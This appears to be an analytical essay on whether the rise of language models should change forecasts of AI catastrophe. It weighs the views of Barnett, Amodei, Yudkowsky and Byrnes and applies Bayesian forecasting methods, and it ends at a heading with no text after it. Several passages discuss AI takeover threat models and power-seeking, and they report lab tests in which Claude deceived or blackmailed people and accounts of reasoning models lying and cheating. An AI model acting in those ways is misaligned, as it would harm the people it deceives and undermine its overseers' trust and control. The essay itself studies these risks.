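Barnett's 2023 argument left open whether an AI would care about the right things. By 2025, some alignment researchers were arguing that it probably would. On the older account, training an AI harder on imperfect measures of success should give it values that people don't share. Developers had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning, but these researchers thought the models had mostly become better at doing what their developers intended. They thought this was because a network learns during pretraining what good behaviour is, so it needs fairly little further training to behave well. Developers could then use each well-behaved model to help train its successor.

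This would weaken the part of the older case that MIRI considers the hardest, making an AI adopt the intended goal. But good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model cares about human values than that it can identify them. A model that gives sensible ratings shows that it can do so, but a model too weak to take over might behave well for several reasons. The optimists recognised this as the main objection and replied that the models' written reasoning was mostly honest and contained no takeover plans. That is reassuring only if the models write down the reasoning that matters.

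Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, have also criticised the evidence for the pessimistic view. They argue that a theory of how deep learning leads to dangerous goals, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, should make predictions about systems that precede a hostile superintelligence, because otherwise nobody can test it in time. If correct, this criticism counts against confidence in catastrophe, but it doesn't show that alignment is easy.

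Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more guarded position in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He addresses the argument that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that gaining power helps with all of them, and will then seek power in the real world. He thinks people who find this conclusive have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that an AI must be focused on "a single, coherent, narrow goal". He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models inherit many humanlike motivations, or personas, from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among them. He adds that later training can teach a model how to go about its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

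If sound, these points weaken both the assumption of a single goal and the step from having goals to seeking power. The observation about mixed motivations is weak by itself, since an AI with many conflicting goals could still find power useful for most of them. The point about methods is stronger. Many people want to be rich but would never consider murder to get there, and an AI with similar scruples might not seek power even where it would help. This is reassuring only if training instils such scruples reliably, which Amodei does not claim. He calls training "more an art than a science", and mentions laboratory tests in which Claude deceived or blackmailed people.

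He therefore denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but still regards it as a real risk. He worries that AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that they will do more damage as the systems become more capable. This worry does not depend on a single account of why AI would seek power. An AI might carry a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion, such as that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also model itself on science fiction about machines that rebel, which is part of the human writing from which it learned what people value. He thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", which implies that alignment cannot be left to happen by default.

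## The view that the surprise leaves the core argument standing

Some people accept that language models took them by surprise but deny that this makes AI any less dangerous. Yudkowsky took this position in a podcast interview in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said that in 2012 he would not have named language models as the way AI would develop, and that they were more "uncannily semi-human" than he could justly have predicted then. He told the interviewer that this had changed his model of intelligence "very little."

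### What Yudkowsky revised

He had changed his mind about several other things:

- He had expected an AI to contain a number of specialised parts, each comparable to the brain's visual cortex. Developers got there sooner by making one general design larger.
- He had doubted that larger networks would lead to general AI. GPT-4 went further than he expected, and he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world.
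- He had given little thought to a period in which AI is near human level, better than people at some things and worse at others. He now expected it to last somewhat longer. A machine with every ability is easier to picture than one with an odd mixture, and he thought this had biased him.
- He had once talked of building an ideal of human values into the first advanced AI. He now called that a stupid idea, and he thought alignment looked far harder than it had 20 years earlier, because nobody can read what goes on inside a large network.

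These changes concern how advanced AI will arrive and how well people will understand it. He kept the argument for catastrophe and still gave humanity almost no chance of surviving.

### Why the route might not matter

In outline, the argument he kept has three steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI works out which actions lead to the outcomes it prefers, and takes them.
2. Its preferences will not be the ones its makers wanted.
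3. Under almost any such preferences, the best outcome has no humans in it, and power helps to bring that outcome about.

Text prediction does not appear in any of these steps. If the language-model path was equally likely whether or not the core claim is true, then the likelihood ratio is 1 and the arrival of chatbots should not change the odds of the claim.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to support the second step. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people want children, sex and ice cream. He imagines offering parents healthier, smarter children whose DNA would be replaced by another material carrying rewritten information. He thinks many would accept once the offer stopped seeming strange, and that smarter people would accept more readily. The interviewer objected that most people still have children, so evolution's "training" has held up fairly well. Yudkowsky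 replied that nobody has made them the offer yet. He likewise thinks an AI's good behaviour is little evidence of its preferences while it has no better way to satisfy them.

However, the second step depends on the route more than it seems to. In the older argument, which Barnett criticised, an AI has the wrong preferences because people cannot specify the right ones, while in the evolutionary version the cause is that training produces something other than what it rewards. Both could be true, and it is fair to keep a conclusion for a different reason. But the new reason needs its own evidence, and one could reply that language models learn from human writing and so might start with something like human motives.

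When the interviewer made that reply, Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays a character does not become the character. A pretrained predictor learns to imitate everyone on the internet and to switch between them on the slightest cue, which no human does. To predict people who plan, it must have the ability to plan, and he suspected that in a smart enough predictor this ability would start to serve something other than imitation. He said this was "not airtight logic".

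He granted that learning from human text might make a good outcome ten times likelier, but described the improvement as "0% instead of 0%". His conclusion depends heavily on his starting probability. If the odds of a good outcome start at one to 100,000, multiplying them by ten changes almost nothing. For someone who started at 5%, the same factor raises the probability to about 34%. So a person could accept his estimate of how much human text helps and still find language models very reassuring.

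### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose thesis concerns superintelligence built with modern methods. As *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes the argument, AI did not stop at human level in chess or Go, and will eventually pass people at everything. Developers grow these systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and they don't understand the mechanisms that result. The summary concludes that the minds they grow are alien and that nobody knows how to give them reliable human values.

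This version of the thesis depends partly on how an AI is made. One premise is that developers trained the network instead of designing it piece by piece, though it doesn't matter whether the network learned from text or from games. The thesis would not cover an AI whose makers understood all its parts.

Readers disagree about how much the book establishes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat it as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, since the AI safety community has no single agreed text. One critic complained that a chapter contained "effectively zero empirical research", and a defender answered that a logical argument about a future technology can be sound without experiments. The defender is right about the argument's form, but logic alone can't establish that training reliably produces alien preferences, because that is a claim about how networks behave.

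Another defender thinks a newcomer would be mistaken to finish this short introduction as pessimistic as its authors, whose pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris liked the first two parts far more than he expected, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he expects the world to change in important ways before someone builds superintelligence, and thinks these changes could affect whether everyone dies.

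### Present models as a separate class

A stronger version of the view holds that the argument was never about systems like language models. Its defenders start from human beings, the only known creatures that can plan in private and reshape the world to suit themselves. Cleverer people can outmanoeuvre less clever ones, and people have fought bitterly over small differences in values. The fear was of artificial systems that would have more of this ability than people do, and stranger values. If experiments show that language models don't scheme, these defenders conclude only that language models are not yet such systems, not that such systems would be safe.

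On this account, language models are safe because they cannot pursue goals through hidden planning, and this also keeps them from doing anything revolutionary. One defender wrote that developers could make them a thousand times larger without danger, but that they would never found new fields of science on their own. The worry is that a researcher will correctly conclude that language models are safe, then make a small change to get around some limitation without noticing that the limitation was what made them safe.

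Critics replied that an AI need not be smarter than people to transform the world. Systems with human abilities that ran a hundred times faster could do more alignment research in a year than people have ever done. A critic also pointed out that an agent might do its serious planning in written text, which people can read, while the computation behind each token stayed too weak for plotting. This critic gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while still limited in this way. If so, most routes to a hidden takeover would be closed, even though the agent as a whole could plan very well. The defender conceded that it was an overstatement to call current models almost irrelevant, and kept only the narrower claim that their limitations may not carry over to general AI.

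Developers have since turned language models into agents that can work for days on loosely specified engineering projects, which takes considerable planning. This challenges the stronger version of the claim, that great ability and danger arrive together. Its defenders can say that these systems are now in the dangerous class, in which case their behaviour is evidence about that class. Or they can say that the threshold is higher than they thought, but the more often they move it, the less useful the claim is for identifying which systems to fear.

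### Byrnes and brain-like AI

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes avoids some of this difficulty by describing the dangerous class of AI in advance. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he agrees that Claude's generally nice behaviour is some reason to feel good about current language models. But he expects them to be replaced by a different kind of AI that uses the same learning methods as the human brain, and he thinks it would be ruthless by default.

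Byrnes's reason is that the two kinds of AI get their abilities from different sources. During pretraining, a network that observes that the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context, so the observation turns directly into behaviour. Nothing like this happens in people. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if she already wants some, or wants to be like Ahmed. Byrnes thinks most people want to fit in with others because of innate social drives, and that an AI without those drives would study people as it studies any other mechanism, to achieve its goals.

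He estimates that imitation supplies about 99% of what makes a language model competent. For example, he supposes that a network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In these partly invented figures, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and later training about eight, so pretraining's share is about 95% rather than 99%. Imitation also brings in human habits and motives, because they produced the text being imitated.

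Byrnes therefore rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actor. A person can predict what someone will say and separately decide what to do about it, but a pretrained predictor does not separate expecting from acting. The two pessimists disagree about what happens inside today's models, and Byrnes's account is much closer to the optimists'.

Brain-like AI, as he describes it, would learn almost everything through reinforcement. He thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 system that taught itself board games and video games, than with a chatbot. Its preferences would come from a reward function that programmers write in code, so the older worry about machines that follow a specification too literally would return. It is hard to reward an AI for behaving well without also rewarding one that misbehaves and is never caught. The AI would also keep learning as it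 worked, so even if it started with good intentions, it might not keep them.

He cites the human brain as evidence that such an AI is possible. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, which is specified by a fairly small genome. He infers that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method and that language models lack it. He guesses that with this method a single gaming graphics card could train an AI to human level, and that progress from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time.

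Many of Byrnes's readers doubt this. Some point out that brains look messier than language models, which makes them odd evidence for a simple method. Another argues that if language models stall, there is little reason to expect a replacement within ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades. A commenter answers that computing power has become cheap. A training run that uses roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. But the commenter does not think such reasons alone justify more than about a 25% chance of a replacement within ten years. Anyone who, like Byrnes, attributes the danger to an undiscovered successor rather than to language models therefore has to multiply that danger by the probability that the successor arrives.

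Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, objects in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that the break would be less sharp. He argues that developers could use a language model as a component of a system like MuZero, and that a weak version of the new AI would come before a strong one. He expects methods such as training on human feedback, and tools for inspecting networks, to carry over. Byrnes thinks training on human feedback works today because it only slightly adjusts a network that has already learned human behaviour in pretraining. In brain-like AI, he argues, the reward would have to produce all the behaviour from scratch, and a system trained that heavily on reward would find the flaws in whatever judged it. This is a good reason to doubt that training on human feedback would carry over, but it does less to answer Greenblatt's point about weak versions, which researchers could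 study.

### What could count against the view

Yudkowsky's interviewer in 2023 compared his position to a witch trial in which the woman is guilty whether or not she burns. If language models made him more pessimistic, what would have made him less so? Yudkowsky said he would have been much more hopeful if AI had developed from the programs of 2001, when people could often tell why a system gave the output it did.

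The answer is coherent. Suppose he had begun with a 90% probability of catastrophe and thought readable and unreadable AI equally likely. If readable AI would have lowered his figure to 85%, then unreadable AI has to raise it to 95%, because the average of the two must equal the 90% he started with. But by giving this answer, he concedes that the route was relevant. The answer would be more persuasive if he had committed to such numbers before he knew which kind of AI would arrive.

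The interviewer also found it odd that a theory could predict the end of the world and nothing before it. Yudkowsky replied that end points can be easier to predict than paths. A spectator can be sure that AlphaGo will win without knowing its moves. However, spectators know what AlphaGo is trying to do and have seen it win before, whereas we don't know what a superintelligence would be trying to do and have never seen one succeed. Yudkowsky also compared a good outcome to winning the lottery, since only a few of the goals an AI might have leave room for people. This comparison supports his argument only if the goals are roughly equally likely, and the interviewer pointed out that we know what these systems learn from. Yudkowsky again answered that humans turned out very different from what evolution selected for, and that one example gives little idea of where AI will end up.

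Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a nearer event on which their views differed. The best they found was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Yudkowsky gave 16% and Christiano 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given it twice the probability. But that evidence is about how fast AI improves, and it has hardly any bearing on whether AI will want to harm anyone.

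Barnett and his co-founders also complain that the theory can't be tested in time, in an essay that a reader reposted with corrections as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The charge is only partly fair to Byrnes, who has made claims that present systems can test. He says language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also says that reinforcement learning on checkable problems favours whatever succeeds, including deceit, so models should become less trustworthy as developers rely more on this training. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. The optimists who think alignment is the likely default see models that mostly do what their developers intended, despite the same growth in reinforcement learning.

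But Byrnes would still believe in the danger if his first prediction failed. If language models do become superintelligent, he expects them to get there through much more reinforcement learning and continuous learning, which would remove the reasons they are safe now. They might also invent brain-like AI themselves. It is reasonable to have two arguments for one conclusion, but evidence has to be able to count against both. A model that got most of its ability from reinforcement learning, kept learning as it worked, and stayed honest when it could gain from deceit would count against the argument about language models. The argument about brain-like AI is harder to test early. Byrnes thinks a single training run might take such an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent, and if he is right, there may be no weaker version to learn from.

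Both men have described developments that would make them more hopeful, and most of these involve people understanding AI better. Byrnes wants a reward function that makes an AI care about people as most humans do, and he thinks the brain contains one that researchers could find. Yudkowsky suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for working out what happens inside GPT-4. He said that once researchers had claimed the money, people could reconsider whether it was safe to build something smarter than themselves.

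He also named one way that models' behavior could prove him wrong, which is that training on human feedback might work "well enough". He imagined careful developers training a model on the writing of kind people who argue validly, until its kindness was more real and less of a pretense. The model might then help to keep its successors kind. He called this a small ray of hope and said most of his hope lay elsewhere, partly because he did not trust the people then in charge to try it.

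## The view that the surprise weakens all detailed forecasts

Barnett thinks language models should make people less worried about AI, and Yudkowsky thinks they change very little. On a third view, the surprise is mainly a lesson about forecasters. Hardly anyone gave much weight to the path AI took, whether they feared general AI or, like many academic experts, called it unknowable or impossible. On this view, optimists and pessimists should both trust their detailed forecasts less and move probability to the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above".

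To follow this advice, a forecaster has to decide how much probability to move. She also has to decide how dangerous the unknown possibilities are, which is harder.

### Whether anyone could have forecast the path

One participant in an online discussion of AI forecasting admits that they were wrong not to take seriously, until about 2018, the idea that general AI might arrive in their lifetime. Progress in deep learning, they say, already justified giving it more than 10% within 50 years. They think, in hindsight, that training on next-token prediction with all the text on the internet was almost enough for general AI, but they doubt that anyone could have known this beforehand, so they do not consider it a mistake to have missed that route. They use "entropy", a word borrowed from physics, for the uncertainty that remains after accounting for all the evidence. In their view, even the early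 signs published by Baidu researchers that language models improve steadily with scale should have made an impartial observer only moderately more confident.

The participant allows two exceptions, the roboticist Hans Moravec and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The participant thinks both men gave fairly precise dates decades ahead for roughly the right reasons, since Moravec saw very early that progress would depend on computing power. Another participant adds that in 2008 Legg's median date was 2028. The first participant would still have given the two men little credence at the time, because dozens of other forecasters turned out to be wrong.

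Moravec's record is weaker than this suggests. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to the wiki page *Moore's Law*. The discussion also credits both men with predicting a date and emphasizing computing power, neither of which has much to do with text prediction. Someone could have agreed with Legg about 2028 and still have expected a reinforcement learner rather than a language model.

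A third participant recalls that in 2016 they gave a probability of about 20% to what people later called the scaling hypothesis. By this they meant that general AI might come from scaling up deep learning or deep reinforcement learning "without any need for major algorithmic breakthroughs". Yet their median date for general AI was still after 2035. They had assumed that scaling would need far more computing power, and they had probably not thought hard enough to make their beliefs consistent. Academic colleagues also disapproved of taking even a 20% chance seriously, which made it harder to feel what the number implied.

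This person was recalling their view after the event, and the category included reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. But if the recollection is accurate, a larger catch-all would not have helped them much. They had already given a useful hypothesis substantial probability but had not worked out what followed from it.

### Popper's argument

Some critics of AI forecasting go further and say that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. They use an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper that future knowledge depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Anyone who could predict the content of such an idea would already have it, so it would no longer be a future discovery. One critic uses this argument against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, and says that admitting the dates may be wrong doesn't answer the objection.

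Popper's argument is sound for predicting the content of a discovery, but people can still estimate the chance that somebody will solve a stated problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave a probability that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad without needing to know how it would do so. The argument also applies poorly to the development of language models, because Mahoney had published the central idea by 1999. People lacked evidence that the idea would work, but Popper's argument does not show that they were unable to estimate its chances.

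The critic of *AI 2027* also applies the argument inconsistently, predicting in the same essay that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. If the growth of knowledge makes forecasting impossible in principle, these predictions are no better than the ones the critic attacks.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a more modest, historical reason for humility. Scientists often list the plausible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one that is left. This works only if the true explanation was on the list. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that scientists' lists have repeatedly been incomplete. When Aristotle's account of motion was dominant, the evidence then available also supported Descartes's later account,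 which nobody had yet conceived. The same happened when Newton's theory replaced Descartes's and when modern physics replaced Newton's. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has formulated, which he calls unconceived alternatives.

Many philosophers think that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a good theory. Philip Kitcher answered such doubts with "give us a rival explanation", and scientists could then judge whether it was serious. Stanford agrees that a possibility is not enough, but he thinks the historical record is evidence that rivals exist, even where nobody can describe one.

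If there is probably an unconceived alternative at least as plausible as the best theory, then a Bayesian should treat the catch-all as at least as probable as the best theory. The best theory's probability then can't exceed 50%, however many of its known rivals scientists eliminate.

Stanford's most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century research on heredity. Darwin, for example, supposed that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring. He did not consider that both might result from a common cause, the genetic material. Other philosophers objected that such cases show the limits of individual scientists, and that the scientific community found the missing ideas fairly soon.

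Ruhmkorff (2011) strengthens this objection in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. If people are bad at noticing tigers, it doesn't follow that there is always a tiger nearby. Likewise, scientists may be bad at noticing alternatives even when there are none left to notice. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's cases can't settle whether current theories have undiscovered rivals, because they are all theories that scientists later discarded. A discarded theory usually gives way to a new idea, so these cases would look the same either way.

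Some philosophers add that science is now much larger than it was and better at finding alternatives. Stanford answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that professional careers, peer review and very large projects have made unorthodox theories harder to pursue. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around.

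AI risk forecasts from 2010 look vulnerable by Dellsén's standard, because the community working on the subject was small and had had little time to search for alternatives. Ruhmkorff's objection about discarded theories is also somewhat persuasive here, since a list of forecasting failures leaves out the forecasts that succeeded.

But the language-model path also differs from Stanford's cases, because his scientists had never thought of the theories that replaced their own, whereas most people who knew of text prediction had passed it over. The surprise is therefore partly a reason to give more probability to known but unpopular ideas, such as Drexler's collections of services or computer emulations of human brains. A forecaster who lowers the probability of her favourite scenario has reason to move some of it to these ideas, rather than all of it to "something else".

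### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

P(new) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a naturalist has trapped 200 moths belonging to 30 species, and has caught 12 of the species only once. The chance that her next moth belongs to a new species is about 12/200, or 6%. To see why, take one moth out of the collection and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. It would have been new only if it was the sole specimen of its species, and that is true of 12 of the 200.

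Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies another family of rules. The simplest is

P(new) = θ / (θ + n)

where the reasoner chooses θ, and a higher θ means that she expects more novelty. One can picture an urn that contains a black ball of weight θ and one coloured ball of weight 1 for each past observation. Drawing the black ball means meeting something new. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed the version with θ = 1 in 1838. If a doctor at a new clinic has seen 19 patients, De Morgan's rule gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the next will have a complaint she has not yet met there. With θ = 5, the chance is 5/24, or 21%.

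This rule gives the same answer whether the 19 patients had two different complaints between them or 15. A more general version corrects this:

P(new) = (θ + αk) / (θ + n)

Here k is the number of kinds seen so far, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the doctor's chance of meeting a new complaint is 10% if she has seen two kinds and 43% if she has seen 15. Schipper shows that both rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so a new complaint does not change the ratios among the probabilities of the familiar ones.

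The rules assume that each observation comes from the same process, so the order makes no difference. For example, a familiar result followed by a new one must be as probable as the reverse. This is reasonable for moths caught in a trap that stays in one place. Schipper mentions existential risk research as a field that could use such rules, but he notes that written history is short and provides little data about human creativity. He therefore treats the results as a person's subjective beliefs.

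Suppose a forecaster applies these rules to the main approaches in the history of AI. She might count four: hand-written rules, statistical learning, deep reinforcement learning and language models. Or she might group the last three as machine learning. She could also count each of the roughly 70 years of AI research as an observation and ask which approach was dominant that year.

| What she counts | Good–Turing | θ/(θ + n), with θ = 1 |
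|---|---|---|
| Four approaches, all different | 4/4 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Four approaches, three of them "machine learning" | 1/4 = 25% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 70 years, no approach dominant for only one year | 0/70 = 0% | 1/71 = 1.4% |

The first two rows concern the next approach and the third concerns the next year, so they are not estimates of quite the same thing. Even so, her answer can range from impossible to certain depending on how she counts, and the history of AI does not determine how she should count.

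More careful counting would not solve the problem. Researchers built language models from neural networks they already had, then improved them with reinforcement learning, so each approach changed the chances of the next. This breaks the assumption that order makes no difference. The count could also include new approaches that failed, whereas the forecaster wants to know what advanced AI will consist of. A large collection of old technology forecasts would be a better sample if forecasters had listed every possibility they considered and given each a probability, but few did.

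### Physicists and supersymmetry

Physicists have a longer record to draw on, and Dawid and Wells (2024) use it to quantify the unknown in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner that nobody has yet observed. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator, to find some of these partners, but it has found none. Dawid and Wells calculate how confident a reasonable physicist could have been before and after this result.

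For each striking observation that supersymmetry or a related theory would explain, Dawid and Wells separately include the possibility that some other theory explains it, rather than using a single catch-all. One such observation is that the strengths of three of the fundamental forces seem to converge at very high energies. They give this a probability of about one in 1,000 if it is a coincidence. It is practically certain if supersymmetry is true together with grand unification, the theory that the three forces have a common origin. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000.

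Now suppose there is a 2.5% chance that an unknown theory explains the convergence. Without supersymmetry and grand unification, the probability of the convergence is no longer 0.001 but

0.025 × 1 + 0.975 × 0.001 ≈ 0.026

and the likelihood ratio falls to about 39. If the chance of a coincidence had been one in a trillion, the ratio would still have been only 40. Dawid and Wells think it is seldom wise to put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1%, so they consider it of little relevance just how enormous a coincidence is.

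They work through the whole calculation for an optimistic physicist, who believes that theorists have probably found most of the promising explanations, and for a pessimistic one, who doubts it.

| Physicist | Chance of an unknown explanation, for most observations | Confidence in supersymmetry before the LHC | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 69% | 54% |
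| Pessimist | 5% | 22% | 19% |

The pessimist also starts with less confidence in the theories, so that row does not isolate the effect of the unknown. The optimist and the neutral physicist start with the same confidence in both theories. Before the LHC, they also disagree about an argument concerning the very different energy scales in physics, but that argument no longer separates them afterwards. The gap between 61% and 54% therefore shows the effect of doubling the chance of an unknown explanation, which is fairly small. All three figures may strike many physicists as too high, since Dawid and Wells themselves report a widespread and substantial loss of confidence in the theory.

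Their method avoids the usual difficulty of estimating the evidence's probability under the catch-all. They define each unknown theory as one that would explain a particular observation, so that observation has probability 1 under that theory. A forecaster could do something similar for AI by setting aside 2.5% for "some unknown reason why trained AI systems adopt the goals their makers intend". No theoretical argument for doom could then make her more than 97.5% sure that AI systems will have other goals. This is a useful check on extreme confidence in either direction. But the neutral physicist's 2.5% rests on a judgement that about one in 40 theories as promising as supersymmetry turns out to work, and nobody has a comparable record for theories about the goals of advanced AI.

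### A model without a catch-all

Researchers at Rethink Priorities faced the same choice when they built a model to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, and they decided against a catch-all. Their model, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), combines 13 views of consciousness, from scientific theories to the informal idea that whatever seems like a person is probably conscious. The researchers asked experts whether a system has each of 206 relevant properties, calculated a probability under each view, and averaged the results, weighting each view by how plausible other experts found it. For the language models of 2024, the evidence counted against consciousness by only a little over one bit, a likelihood ratio of 0.433.

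Shiller and colleagues recognise that the true theory of consciousness may be one that nobody has developed. They considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but they did not know what prior to give it or what it would predict about any system. They also thought that some of their broader views could stand in for undiscovered theories. For example, someone who expects a future theory to involve an unknown property of brains can use general similarity to animals as a rough guide. Another option they mention is to generate a theory at random each time the model runs, by choosing which features of a system count as evidence and how strongly.

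A random theory would give the unknown a definite likelihood, but that likelihood would depend on which features the researchers listed and how they chose among them, so readers could learn little from it about theories that use other features. Leaving out the catch-all is more transparent, provided readers remember that the average excludes unknown theories. Suppose the average over the listed views is 30%, and a reader wants to give 20% of the weight to an unknown theory. The new average would be 25% if that theory put the probability of consciousness at 5%, and 43% if it put the probability at 95%, and the reader has no way of choosing between these figures.

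### What a larger catch-all does to the risk

The same difficulty affects estimates of AI risk. If c is the probability in the catch-all, r is the risk of catastrophe under the listed hypotheses, and u is the risk under the unknown ones, then

overall risk = (1 − c) × r + c × u

Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 5%, a pessimist puts it at 95%, and neither has kept a catch-all for possibilities they have not thought of. Both now agree to set aside 30% for one.

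| Risk in the unknown cases | Optimist's new estimate | Pessimist's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 68% |
| 50% | 19% | 82% |
| 95% | 32% | 95% |

The size of the catch-all limits how far each estimate can move, and u determines the direction. If a forecaster thinks the unknown cases are exactly as dangerous as the known ones, her estimate does not move.

Some people expect humility to pull everyone towards the middle. One forum commenter argued that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The 50% row of the table shows this. But 50% is not neutral. Someone who divides the future into catastrophe and everything else might begin with a half, while someone who divides it into catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity might begin with a third. A person who notes that no past technology has wiped out humanity would choose a much lower figure.

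Some people start with a low estimate of the danger and need arguments to raise it, while others start with a high one and need arguments to lower it. If the surprise makes both groups trust all detailed arguments less, each moves back towards its starting estimate, and they may end up further apart.

Pessimists can also defend a high value of u. Yudkowsky's argument is supposed to cover almost any sufficiently capable AI, including kinds that nobody has imagined. If it does, the unknown cases are about as dangerous as the known ones, and a pessimist can give the catch-all more probability without becoming less worried. The third view then relies on the outcome of the dispute between the other two over whether the core argument depends on how AI is made.

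There is some reason to think u should be lower than a pessimist's r. One forum writer who takes AI risk seriously is uneasy about estimates such as 80% by 2070, partly because the arguments people discover and pass on are a selected set. If people who fear catastrophe do most of the searching, they will probably find more routes to catastrophe than reasons why those routes would fail. The considerations they have missed would then tend to favour safety. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown, and companies that want to sell AI have a motive to look for reasons to expect safety.

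Others think that ignorance should make people more cautious. Scott Alexander wrote *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that every particular outcome of advanced AI is a distant possibility, that catastrophe is only one of them, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander said it is a mistake to treat uncertainty as safety. He put the risk of catastrophe at 33%, and said Cowen's argument would still be bad if AI turned out perfectly well.

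Alexander is right about this. If there are 100 equally likely futures and 30 of them are catastrophic, each catastrophe has a probability of only 1%, but the total risk is 30%. Dividing the future into more possibilities makes each one less likely without reducing the total risk. But his reply does not show that the unknown possibilities are especially dangerous, since they also include safeguards and benefits that nobody has thought of.

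The better argument for caution is that people can't recover from extinction, so a small risk of it may justify expensive precautions. One forum writer who finds it hard to commit to any outcome still thinks that even a 1% chance of doom calls for action. Someone who reasons this way can give the catch-all hypothesis more probability, lower her estimate of the risk, and still support the same precautions. Her ignorance may also lead her to prefer measures that would help with many kinds of AI, such as keeping the ability to stop a training run, over measures designed for a single scenario.

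A forecaster who finds no good reason to choose any value of u can report a range instead. With 30% in the catch-all, the optimist's estimate lies between 3.5% and 33.5%, and the pessimist's lies between 66.5% and 96.5%. Each range is as wide as the catch-all. This is the most candid of the three responses, and it still prevents the pessimist from claiming 99% and the optimist from being sure that the risk is below 10%.

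But these two people's ranges do not overlap, and would begin to only if the catch-all held about 47% of the probability, which is close to what Stanford's argument would suggest for a fundamental scientific theory. Below that, the optimist and the pessimist still disagree, even if each makes the assumption about the unknown cases that most favors the other's view.

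## Whether a worldview loses credit for what it failed to predict

Under Bayes' rule, an event lowers a worldview's probability relative to a rival's only if the event was more probable under the rival. Critics often say that the pessimists shouldn't be trusted about what comes next because they did not foresee language models. As an argument about evidence, this is incomplete without a reason to think that language models were more probable under a rival worldview.

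Suppose a person thinks two worldviews equally probable, and then something happens that surprises nearly everyone. The table shows three invented cases.

| Probability of the event under the first worldview | Under the second | Evidence for the second | New probability of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 1 bit | 33% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5.3 bits | 2.4% |

The first worldview does equally badly in the first two cases, but it keeps all of its probability in one and loses a third of it in the other. In the last case it loses nearly all of its probability, although someone who held the second worldview thought the event only 4% likely and could hardly claim to have predicted it.

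When there are more than two worldviews, a worldview's probability falls if the event was less probable under it than on average across all of them. Suppose three worldviews start with a third each, and the event had probabilities of 2%, 4% and 0.1% under them. The average is about 2.03%. The first worldview ends at 32.8%, almost where it began. The second rises to 65.6%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the third, which falls to 1.6%.

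A worldview should lose credit for failing to predict language models only if a rival did better, and most optimists and sceptics had not expected them either. Pessimists who expected AI to advance through reinforcement learning did predict the route less well than Matt Mahoney, but he drew no conclusions about danger from his work on text prediction. Whether these pessimists should also lose credit for their views on danger depends on how closely they had tied those views to the route they expected.

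### The core claim and the failed assumption

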